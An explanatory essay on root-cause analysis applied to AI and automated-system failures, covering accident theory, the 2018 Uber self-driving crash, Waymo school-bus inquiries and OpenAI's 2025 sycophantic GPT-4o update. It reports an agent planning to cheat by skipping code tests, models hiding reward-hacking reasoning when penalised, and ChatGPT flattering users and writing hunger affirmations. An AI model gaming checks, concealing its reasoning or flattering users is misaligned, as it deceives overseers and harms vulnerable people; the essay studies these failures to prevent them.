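# Root-Cause Analysis of AI System Failures

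## What a root cause is, and why accidents have several

Root-cause analysis is the practice of working back from an accident or malfunction to the conditions that made it possible, so that an organisation can change them. Most of its theory comes from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and the chemical industry. Regulators have begun to ask AI developers to do it too. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a "root cause analysis" of incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) pointed out that the EU had not yet described how to carry one out.

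In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that tells customers whether they can safely take two medicines together. The chatbot looks up each pair in a table that it imports every night from an outside supplier. One Monday, it starts telling customers that several dangerous pairs are safe.

1. Why did the chatbot give wrong answers? The table had no entries for those pairs, and the chatbot treated a missing entry as "no known interaction".
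2. Why were the entries missing? The supplier had changed the format of some entries, and Sunday night's import dropped all of those.
3. Why did nobody notice? The import raises an alarm only if the table shrinks by more than 5 per cent, and it had shrunk by 2.
4. Why 5 per cent? An engineer chose that figure two years earlier, when only pharmacists used the table and they checked it against their own knowledge.
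5. Why did nobody revisit the figure when the chain built a public chatbot on the table? The chain had no step at which anyone reviewed an old component before a new product came to depend on it.

An investigator who stops at the first answer restores some entries, one who stops at the third tightens an alarm, and one who stops at the fifth adds a review step for every new product. The facts alone don't determine which stopping point is right, and a sixth question would lead to budgets and management. The questions also branch, since an investigator could instead ask why the supplier changed its format without warning. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson called the choice of a root cause "a purely pragmatic question regarding the stopping rule". She added that when the purpose is blame, the search often stops at the first person or thing that can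 be blamed.

Leveson's main example is an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon named Rozo and then typed R into the flight computer, where R was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The computer turned the aircraft towards mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilot made the request and then typed R, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between the two events. They include a captain who skipped the usual check with his colleague, a chart whose code for Rozo did not match the computer's, pilots whose training had not covered duplicate codes, and the lack of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains how the request led to the wrong turn, and each points to a different party.

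A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and others like it, and most failures have several. The first half of the definition is a "but-for" test: but for this condition, the accident would not have happened. That test alone admits far too many conditions. Hopkins (2023) observed in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* that an injured worker would also have escaped injury by staying at home that day, and that the list of such conditions is endless. He would keep the ones that somebody can control. The words "and others like it" narrow the list further. For example, restoring the pharmacy's missing entries would protect only customers who ask about those pairs.

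### The vocabulary of an incident

Sunday night's import was the *trigger*, the last event before the failure. In AI systems the trigger is often a software release or an action by the system itself. The 5 per cent alarm and the chatbot's handling of missing entries were *latent gaps*, weaknesses in design, procedure or oversight that do no harm until other events expose them.

A *safeguard layer* is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Suppose that, besides the import alarm, the chain had three checks on the chatbot's answers: a filter that blocked anything contradicting the table, a second AI model that reviewed what the filter let through, and a pharmacist at head office who checked the day's answers against the table. A single fault in the table would defeat all three checks, which is called a *common-cause failure*.

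On Monday afternoon a pharmacist in one of the chain's shops recognises one of the pairs from memory, refuses the sale and calls head office, which switches the chatbot off. No customer is harmed. This is a *contained incident*, a failure of control that someone or something stopped or limited before it did severe harm. The chain then writes a *post-mortem*, a review of what happened, what caused it and what will change. It should identify the same root causes as it would have after a death.

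### Three accounts of how accidents happen

The picture of layers with gaps comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error* (2000), he compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

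Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and broken rules, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. They include weaknesses in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, and working conditions that provoke error, such as understaffing. Reason wrote that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". He first used the term latent errors. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), he changed it on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who had worked with him on an early version of the model, because a decision can create such a condition without being an error.

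An investigator who follows Reason lists the defences that should have stopped the harm and looks for the hole in each. The investigator then traces each hole to the decision that caused it, however far removed that decision was from the last person to touch the system.

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow counted four failures in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced indications that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

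Perrow traced the danger to two properties of the plant. *Complex interaction* means that parts share connections and feed back on one another while operators see only indirect signs of what is happening, so small failures can combine in ways nobody anticipated. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so if a teacher falls ill, someone finds a substitute. When a dam breaks, everyone understands why, because a dam is simple even though it is tightly coupled. A system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that trying harder would not have prevented. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he thought they were rare.

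Perrow also used the label sparingly. He excluded the chemical release at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because in each of them designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. In the pure case, "no one did anything seriously wrong". This qualifies the claim that failures are chains of reasonable decisions. Perrow did as much as anyone to move attention away from individual blame, but he still thought preventable accidents far outnumbered blameless ones. An investigator following his account would ask whether several failures interacted or one part broke, which connections the parts shared, and how much time anyone had to intervene.

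Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from accidents in which nothing breaks. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just been added, and the cooling water was only beginning to increase. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though every component, including the software, had met its specification.

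Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system has to stay within certain limits, and an accident happens when its controls, which may be valves, programs, managers or regulators, fail to enforce one of them. Any controller acts on a picture of the system's current state, which it updates through feedback. When the feedback is wrong, late or missing, an action that is sensible given that picture can be dangerous. So the investigator asks which limit the system crossed, what should have enforced it, and what information reached the person or program in charge. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, sorts the answers into the events themselves, the conditions that directly produced them, and systemic factors such as complacency or poor management of change. She expects correcting the systemic factors to have the widest benefit, because they contribute to many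 different losses.

The choice of account may affect what people find. Leveson reports one direct comparison, at a fertiliser plant that had had a hydrogen fire. An expert team that did not know about the fire examined the design with HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from intended conditions. The team produced 436 actions but overlooked a valve cutoff whose absence had contributed to the fire. A second team, less than half the size and also unaware of the fire, used a method built on Leveson's model and anticipated the causes. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson invented the theory behind the successful method.

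### Objections to root causes and to Swiss cheese

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, called the search for a root cause "fundamentally wrong". He argued that complex systems have many defences, so a catastrophe requires several faults, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Such systems always contain flaws, but they keep running because people and spare capacity compensate. In his view, picking out one flaw afterwards as *the* cause satisfies a social need to blame something specific and adds nothing to the technical understanding. *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post that applies his view to website outages, adds that engineers also settle on a single cause because they find failure uncomfortable to discuss and want the investigation over with.

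A plural definition answers most of this criticism. Cook's premise that each fault is necessary even supports it, since removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. His point about remedies is harder to answer. He argued that the exact combination of flaws will almost certainly never recur, so a fix aimed at the last step adds little safety, while every added rule or device makes the system more complex. That is a good reason to prefer the fifth answer in the pharmacy case to the first. It is also an argument against the habit of ending every investigation with a new safeguard.

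Larouzee and Le Coze record a different complaint about the Swiss cheese model, which critics find simplistic and too general. The generality is the more serious problem, because a model that fits every accident equally well does not explain why a particular one happened. After any accident, an investigator can find holes and say that they lined up. Reason himself expected investigators to find more latent conditions the deeper they looked.

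Its defenders reply that it was never meant for prediction. Larouzee and Le Coze value the idea for its advice to look for latent conditions and remove them before an accident. Hopkins similarly argues that prevention requires learning how an accident could have been avoided, and that a list of necessary conditions is enough for that. He also rejects Leveson's charge that Reason had reinvented an older picture of accidents as falling dominoes. The first domino's fall is sufficient to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model a second barrier normally holds when the first has failed.

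These replies justify using the model as a guide for inspection, but they do not show that a hole found after an accident contributed to it. Perrow supplies the missing test, which is to check whether plants without accidents had the same conditions. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody visits the plants that had both and no accident. His example is a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. US safety inspectors declared the plant very safe, but it had an accident shortly afterwards, and when they returned they called it an accident waiting to happen. Knowing the outcome had changed their verdict, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

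### The arithmetic of layers

Layers are attractive because their failure rates multiply, provided that the failures are independent. Suppose that each of the pharmacy's three checks misses one dangerous answer in 100, and that a miss by one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all three miss the same answer is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a shared fault, such as a gap in the common table, defeats all three at once for one dangerous answer in 1,000. The combined rate becomes

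1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/1,000.

That is a thousand times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. Adding another check helps a great deal if the check does not depend on the table, and barely helps otherwise.

| Arrangement (each check misses 1 in 100 on its own) | Dangerous answers that get through, per million |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 1 |
| Three checks with the shared fault | about 1,001 |
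| Four checks, all with the shared fault | about 1,000 |
| Three checks with the shared fault, and a fourth that is immune to it | about 10 |

The pharmacist behind the counter was an immune check because she relied on her memory. Testing the checks one at a time would not have shown how much depended on her, because each of the other three would still have caught about 99 in 100 dangerous answers.

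Real layers often share faults. Hopkins concedes that barriers are often not fully independent and that sometimes the collapse of one brings down the rest. Extra layers can also introduce new faults. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to guard against errors. Every software problem in flight testing came from the program that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

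The multiplication also assumes that failures are random, which may not hold for some AI systems. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. Developers often test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should isolate a model's actions from other systems and the internet. An agent can make many attempts at a task. If a safeguard fails in one of every million random attempts, the chance that it fails at least once in a thousand attempts is about one in a thousand. But an agent's attempts need not be random. Training rewards a model for high scores, which can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model earns a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. If the model does this by exploiting a gap in a safeguard, training makes it more likely to exploit that gap again.

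Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the *chain of thought*, gives investigators a kind of evidence they would not have at a chemical plant. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan in its chain of thought to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. They also report that the researchers who described that case found that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking can lead it to hide the behaviour. A developer who trains against the visible reasoning may therefore lose the evidence without fixing the problem.

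### How a reasonable decision leaves a gap

The engineer who set the pharmacy's alarm at 5 per cent made a defensible choice, because small changes in the table were routine and trained people checked what it showed. The choice rested on an assumption about who would use the table. Two years later that assumption was no longer true, but the alarm was still set at 5 per cent. In Leveson's view, most accidents follow a change, planned or unplanned, in the assumptions on which a design's safety rested. Her earlier paper gives one reason people miss such changes. Most decisions are sound by the standards of the department that makes them, but their safety can depend on other departments' decisions, which no single department can see.

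These grounds do not excuse everybody. Reason cites a finding that some 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, but that figure concerns mechanics and is little evidence about the managers who set their schedules. Leveson describes a long run of economies at Bhopal, with refrigeration switched off, maintenance put off and staff cut, none of which was by itself a decision to run an unsafe plant. Perrow, writing about the same plant, finds large mistakes that were clearly avoidable. Both descriptions can be true, since a series of small steps may contain several that nobody should have taken. Investigators therefore have to judge each decision separately, both as it stood when someone made it and as it stood when its assumption failed.

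An explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014 shows how the two verdicts can differ. The plant was restarting after a short stop, and the procedure was to warm the reactors with a liquid, ethylbenzene, in contact with catalyst pellets. Scientific tests had originally shown that the two would not react. The procedure was reasonable on that evidence, and both operators and designers believed a runaway reaction was impossible. But the catalyst's composition changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests. According to Leveson, the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions had prevented an explosion. She could not establish from the accident report whether the analysts at Moerdijk never received that information or received it and thought it did not apply to their plant.

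## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own experimental software. An operator in the driver's seat had instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash to a fraction of a second from the car's data and video of both the road and the operator.

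### The last six seconds

The car scanned its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It gave most objects a likely goal, such as continuing along a lane, and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal, so it treated them as standing still.

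The radar first picked up Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Class | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar; predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Other | Detected her by lidar as a new object; predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded her earlier positions; predicted that she would stay still |
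| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Discarded her earlier positions at each switch; alternated between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded her earlier positions; predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the lane to the left |
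| 1.5 | Other | Discarded her earlier positions; placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded her earlier positions; placed her fully in the car's path and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the pause, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Disengaged as the operator took the wheel |
| 0 | – | Impact at 39 mph |

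The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. When it briefly classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane, as traffic there usually does. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown her crossing the road. The car slowed slightly shortly before the impact only because its route included a right turn ahead.

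Uber had deliberately built in the one-second pause. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up too abruptly. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the pause, the car braked if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

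The pause probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the pause began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph, because those limits also made the braking build up slowly.

An attentive operator could still have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, after which Herzberg was in plain view under the street lights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that avoided the collision. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left.

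### The decisions behind the crash

In Reason's terms, several holes had lined up. Uber had made most of them itself, for reasons of very different quality.

The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road unless the pedestrian was at a crosswalk. The NTSB's report gives no reason for this omission, or for the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Any experimental system will lack some abilities, and investigators accepted that classifying objects is hard, but testing software that could not assign jaywalkers a crossing goal was defensible only if something else reliably protected them.

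Uber had a better justification for the one-second pause: it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. There is some support for that fear, since in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. The Board accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable, but it objected to the rule that applied after the pause, which prohibited hard braking whenever a collision was unavoidable. That rule is hard to defend because a slower impact is less likely to kill.

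The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched them off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Both problems were real, but Uber's replacement was in some respects less capable than Volvo's system. In Volvo's simulations, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at the top of the speed range for which Volvo had designed pedestrian braking. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, later restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and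 a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. Switching the system off was defensible as a temporary measure on a test track, but Uber needed to replace it before driving on public roads.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, gave both jobs to one person, and used the spare staff to run more cars. But the second person had also helped watch the road and given the driver a reason to keep watching it. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators. Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, an effect called automation complacency. The change was defensible only if Uber closely supervised the remaining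 operators.

Uber did not supervise its operators closely. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award from the company. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where Herzberg later died. Uber's failure to review the recordings routinely was its least defensible decision, because it already had the cameras and evidence that operators were using their phones.

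The missing jaywalking ability, the pause, the decision not to brake hard and the disabled Volvo system all left the operator as the fallback. When she looked at her phone, all four lost that fallback at once, which makes this a common-cause failure. Someone reviewing the whole design might have noticed the pattern, but that was nobody's full-time job. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, without experience in safety management. There is no obvious excuse for these gaps at a company testing on public roads, and the NTSB's report gives no reason for them.

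Arizona did not fill them. A 2015 governor's order let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. Arizona had a stricter model in California, which had required permits since 2014, but Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had issued no guidance, and federal guidance was voluntary. Light regulation of a new technology was arguably defensible in 2015 but much harder to defend after the crash. Yet when the NTSB published its report in late 2019, Arizona still let other developers test the way Uber had.

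### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The Board placed its findings at three levels:

1. The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.
2. Uber contributed through inadequate assessment of risk, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The Board attributed all three to the unit's poor safety culture.
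3. Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this ranking contradicts the report's own evidence. The Board accepted that people lose vigilance when they supervise reliable automation, and the operator had completed the same route 73 times. Green considers this loss of vigilance inevitable and finds it inexplicable that the Board still named the operator as the cause.

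His argument applies better to monitoring in general than to this operator. She was already streaming the show when she took the car onto public roads, and she knew that Uber banned phones, so her distraction cannot be explained only by attention drifting on a long, uneventful drive. The Board called one of her long glances deliberate. Still, occasional checks alone had caught 18 of her colleagues breaking the same rule. Uber could not have predicted who would use a phone or when, but it had good reason to expect that some operators would. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, made a similar point in a concurring statement, declining to call the crash an accident because he considered everything except its time and place predictable.

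The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil damages cases. The criminal case nevertheless followed the NTSB's ranking of causes. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company (Streetsblog California, 2019), but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

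### Who could have prevented it most reliably

The ranking changes if the aim is to find who could most dependably have prevented the death. The operator could have prevented it that night by watching the road. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and over that many trips a safeguard that depends on one person's unbroken attention will sometimes fail, whoever the operator is.

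Uber was in the best position to prevent the crash. It could have left the factory braking on, kept a second operator in the car, or had the software keep the record of Herzberg's positions. A camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away would probably have helped too. These measures would have protected other pedestrians on every trip. Their absence fits the definition of a root cause better than the operator's distraction does, because replacing her with another unsupervised operator would have left the danger in place.

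Arizona could have required every developer to submit a safety plan. This could have reached companies other than Uber, but it would probably have been less dependable than a change inside the company, because a plan would have helped only if officials had examined it critically and the company had followed it. Uber's written rules looked respectable. They included a phone ban, a training course of at least three weeks, and a drug-testing policy that Uber applied only sporadically.

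The last factor is that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk. The nearest one was 380 feet to the north, and signs directed pedestrians to use it. But a driving system has to cope with people who ignore signs, and a company cannot retrain the public. An X-shaped brick pattern on the central reservation also looked like a footpath leading to the spot where she crossed. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB described the bricks but did not list them among the causes.

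### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

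Uber's later technical changes are the best evidence about its original choices. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority, so the factory system could stay on. Both obstacles could therefore have been solved within months. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked in an emergency without delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although the lower speed limit made this an easier test than driving in Tempe.

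In a simulation of the crash, Uber's updated software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company had planned some of its technical changes before the crash. Uber expected to finish building its new safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

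### Investigating driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Two federal agencies still share this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. The NTSB has no enforcement power, but companies typically adopt its recommendations, as Lung and Carlson (2026) noted in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB to publish initial facts within 30 days and a full report after 12 to 24 months.

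An inquiry can begin with a company's own report. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision that day, and NHTSA opened an evaluation five days later, according to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo argued that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the 14 mph figure came from Waymo's own model.

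On the same day, the NTSB opened a separate inquiry into Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, that had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off, which state law forbids. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued. By late January the Austin school district had documented 23, according to Blad. Waymo replied that none had involved a collision, and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It also told CBS News that human drivers in the district had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). A fair comparison of those totals would require knowing how many school buses each group encountered.

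One of the later violations took place on 12 January 2026, when a car passed a bus loading children. According to the Board's preliminary findings, as described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but a remote worker assisting the car wrongly answered "No" to a question about the bus's signals. A trade magazine ran the story as *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026), but the Board had not determined that. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) carries a notice that its information is preliminary and may change. The remote worker's answer may turn out to be the trigger, but investigators still have to explain why the car needed a person to answer that question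 and why one wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus. As in Tempe, a person was the last safeguard, and the first headlines focused on that person's mistake.

The Board later added a violation of 25 March to its inquiry, Talk1370 reported. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the software update was an adequate remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarised the agency's filing, in which most of the incidents counted came after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The agency's count means that Waymo's update left at least one cause in place. It does not prove that the update failed, because the cars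 may have met more buses afterwards, or schools may have been watching them more closely.

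## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that the update had gone wrong. ChatGPT was telling people that they were geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more disturbing exchange, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

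This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published within days. In a fuller post-mortem published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

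OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". The training process had raised the scores OpenAI set it up to raise, and, as in Leveson's chemical plant, no component had broken.

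### How a useful signal came to reward flattery

To make a ChatGPT model, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

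The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and the chatbot's memory of a user, as well as fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

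Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that is bound to lose money. The chatbot could honestly point out the loss or flatter the user by praising the plan. The primary signal gives the honest answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 6, while users would give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 8. Engineers are considering two changes. The first makes user ratings count for 30 per cent of the reward. The second improves the chatbot's memory so that it can tailor its praise to the user, which raises the users' score for the flattering answer from 8 to 10.

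| Changes made | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 |
| Memory only | 8 | 6 |
| User ratings only | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 |
| Both | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would see the honest answer score higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery on similar questions. A heavier weight on user ratings would have the same effect without the memory change. If they counted for half the reward, the flattering answer would score 7 and the honest one 6.5. This is a mild form of reward hacking, which took a more dangerous form in OpenAI's agents in 2026.

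The real weights are not public, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Still, the example shows why it was reasonable to try adding the thumbs signal, and why testing each change separately could not show whether the combination was safe. OpenAI did test the combination, so the outcome depended on what those tests measured.

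### What the checks measured

OpenAI had four kinds of checks before a full release: offline evaluations, A/B tests, safety evaluations and hands-on testing by experts. Offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, a small group of users receives the new version so the company can compare their behaviour with that of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
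|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
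| Expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful and in keeping with the Model Spec | Some said it felt slightly off |

None of the numerical checks tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly looked for users trying to misuse the model, but here the model was behaving badly towards ordinary users. The A/B test had a deeper problem, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If users approve of flattery, training on their approval produces more of it, and the flattering model will score well on a test of their approval. This was a common-cause failure, since users' taste for flattery distorted the training and also defeated the check on the training. A larger test would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked being flattered.

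In its first account, OpenAI gave a related explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer. It is weak evidence of whether the advice was good or whether the person will still value it a month later.

### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

At Uber, the last safeguard failed because the operator was not watching, but some of OpenAI's testers did notice a problem. The testers were experienced model designers who spent long sessions talking to each new version, which staff called a "vibe check".

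Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, including a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The member told them that the team had found the new version off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

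Both accounts could be accurate, since people can discuss a problem on Slack without recording it as a test result. Neither establishes whether the people who approved the release had seen the discussion. If they had, they received a much clearer warning than OpenAI's post-mortem implies.

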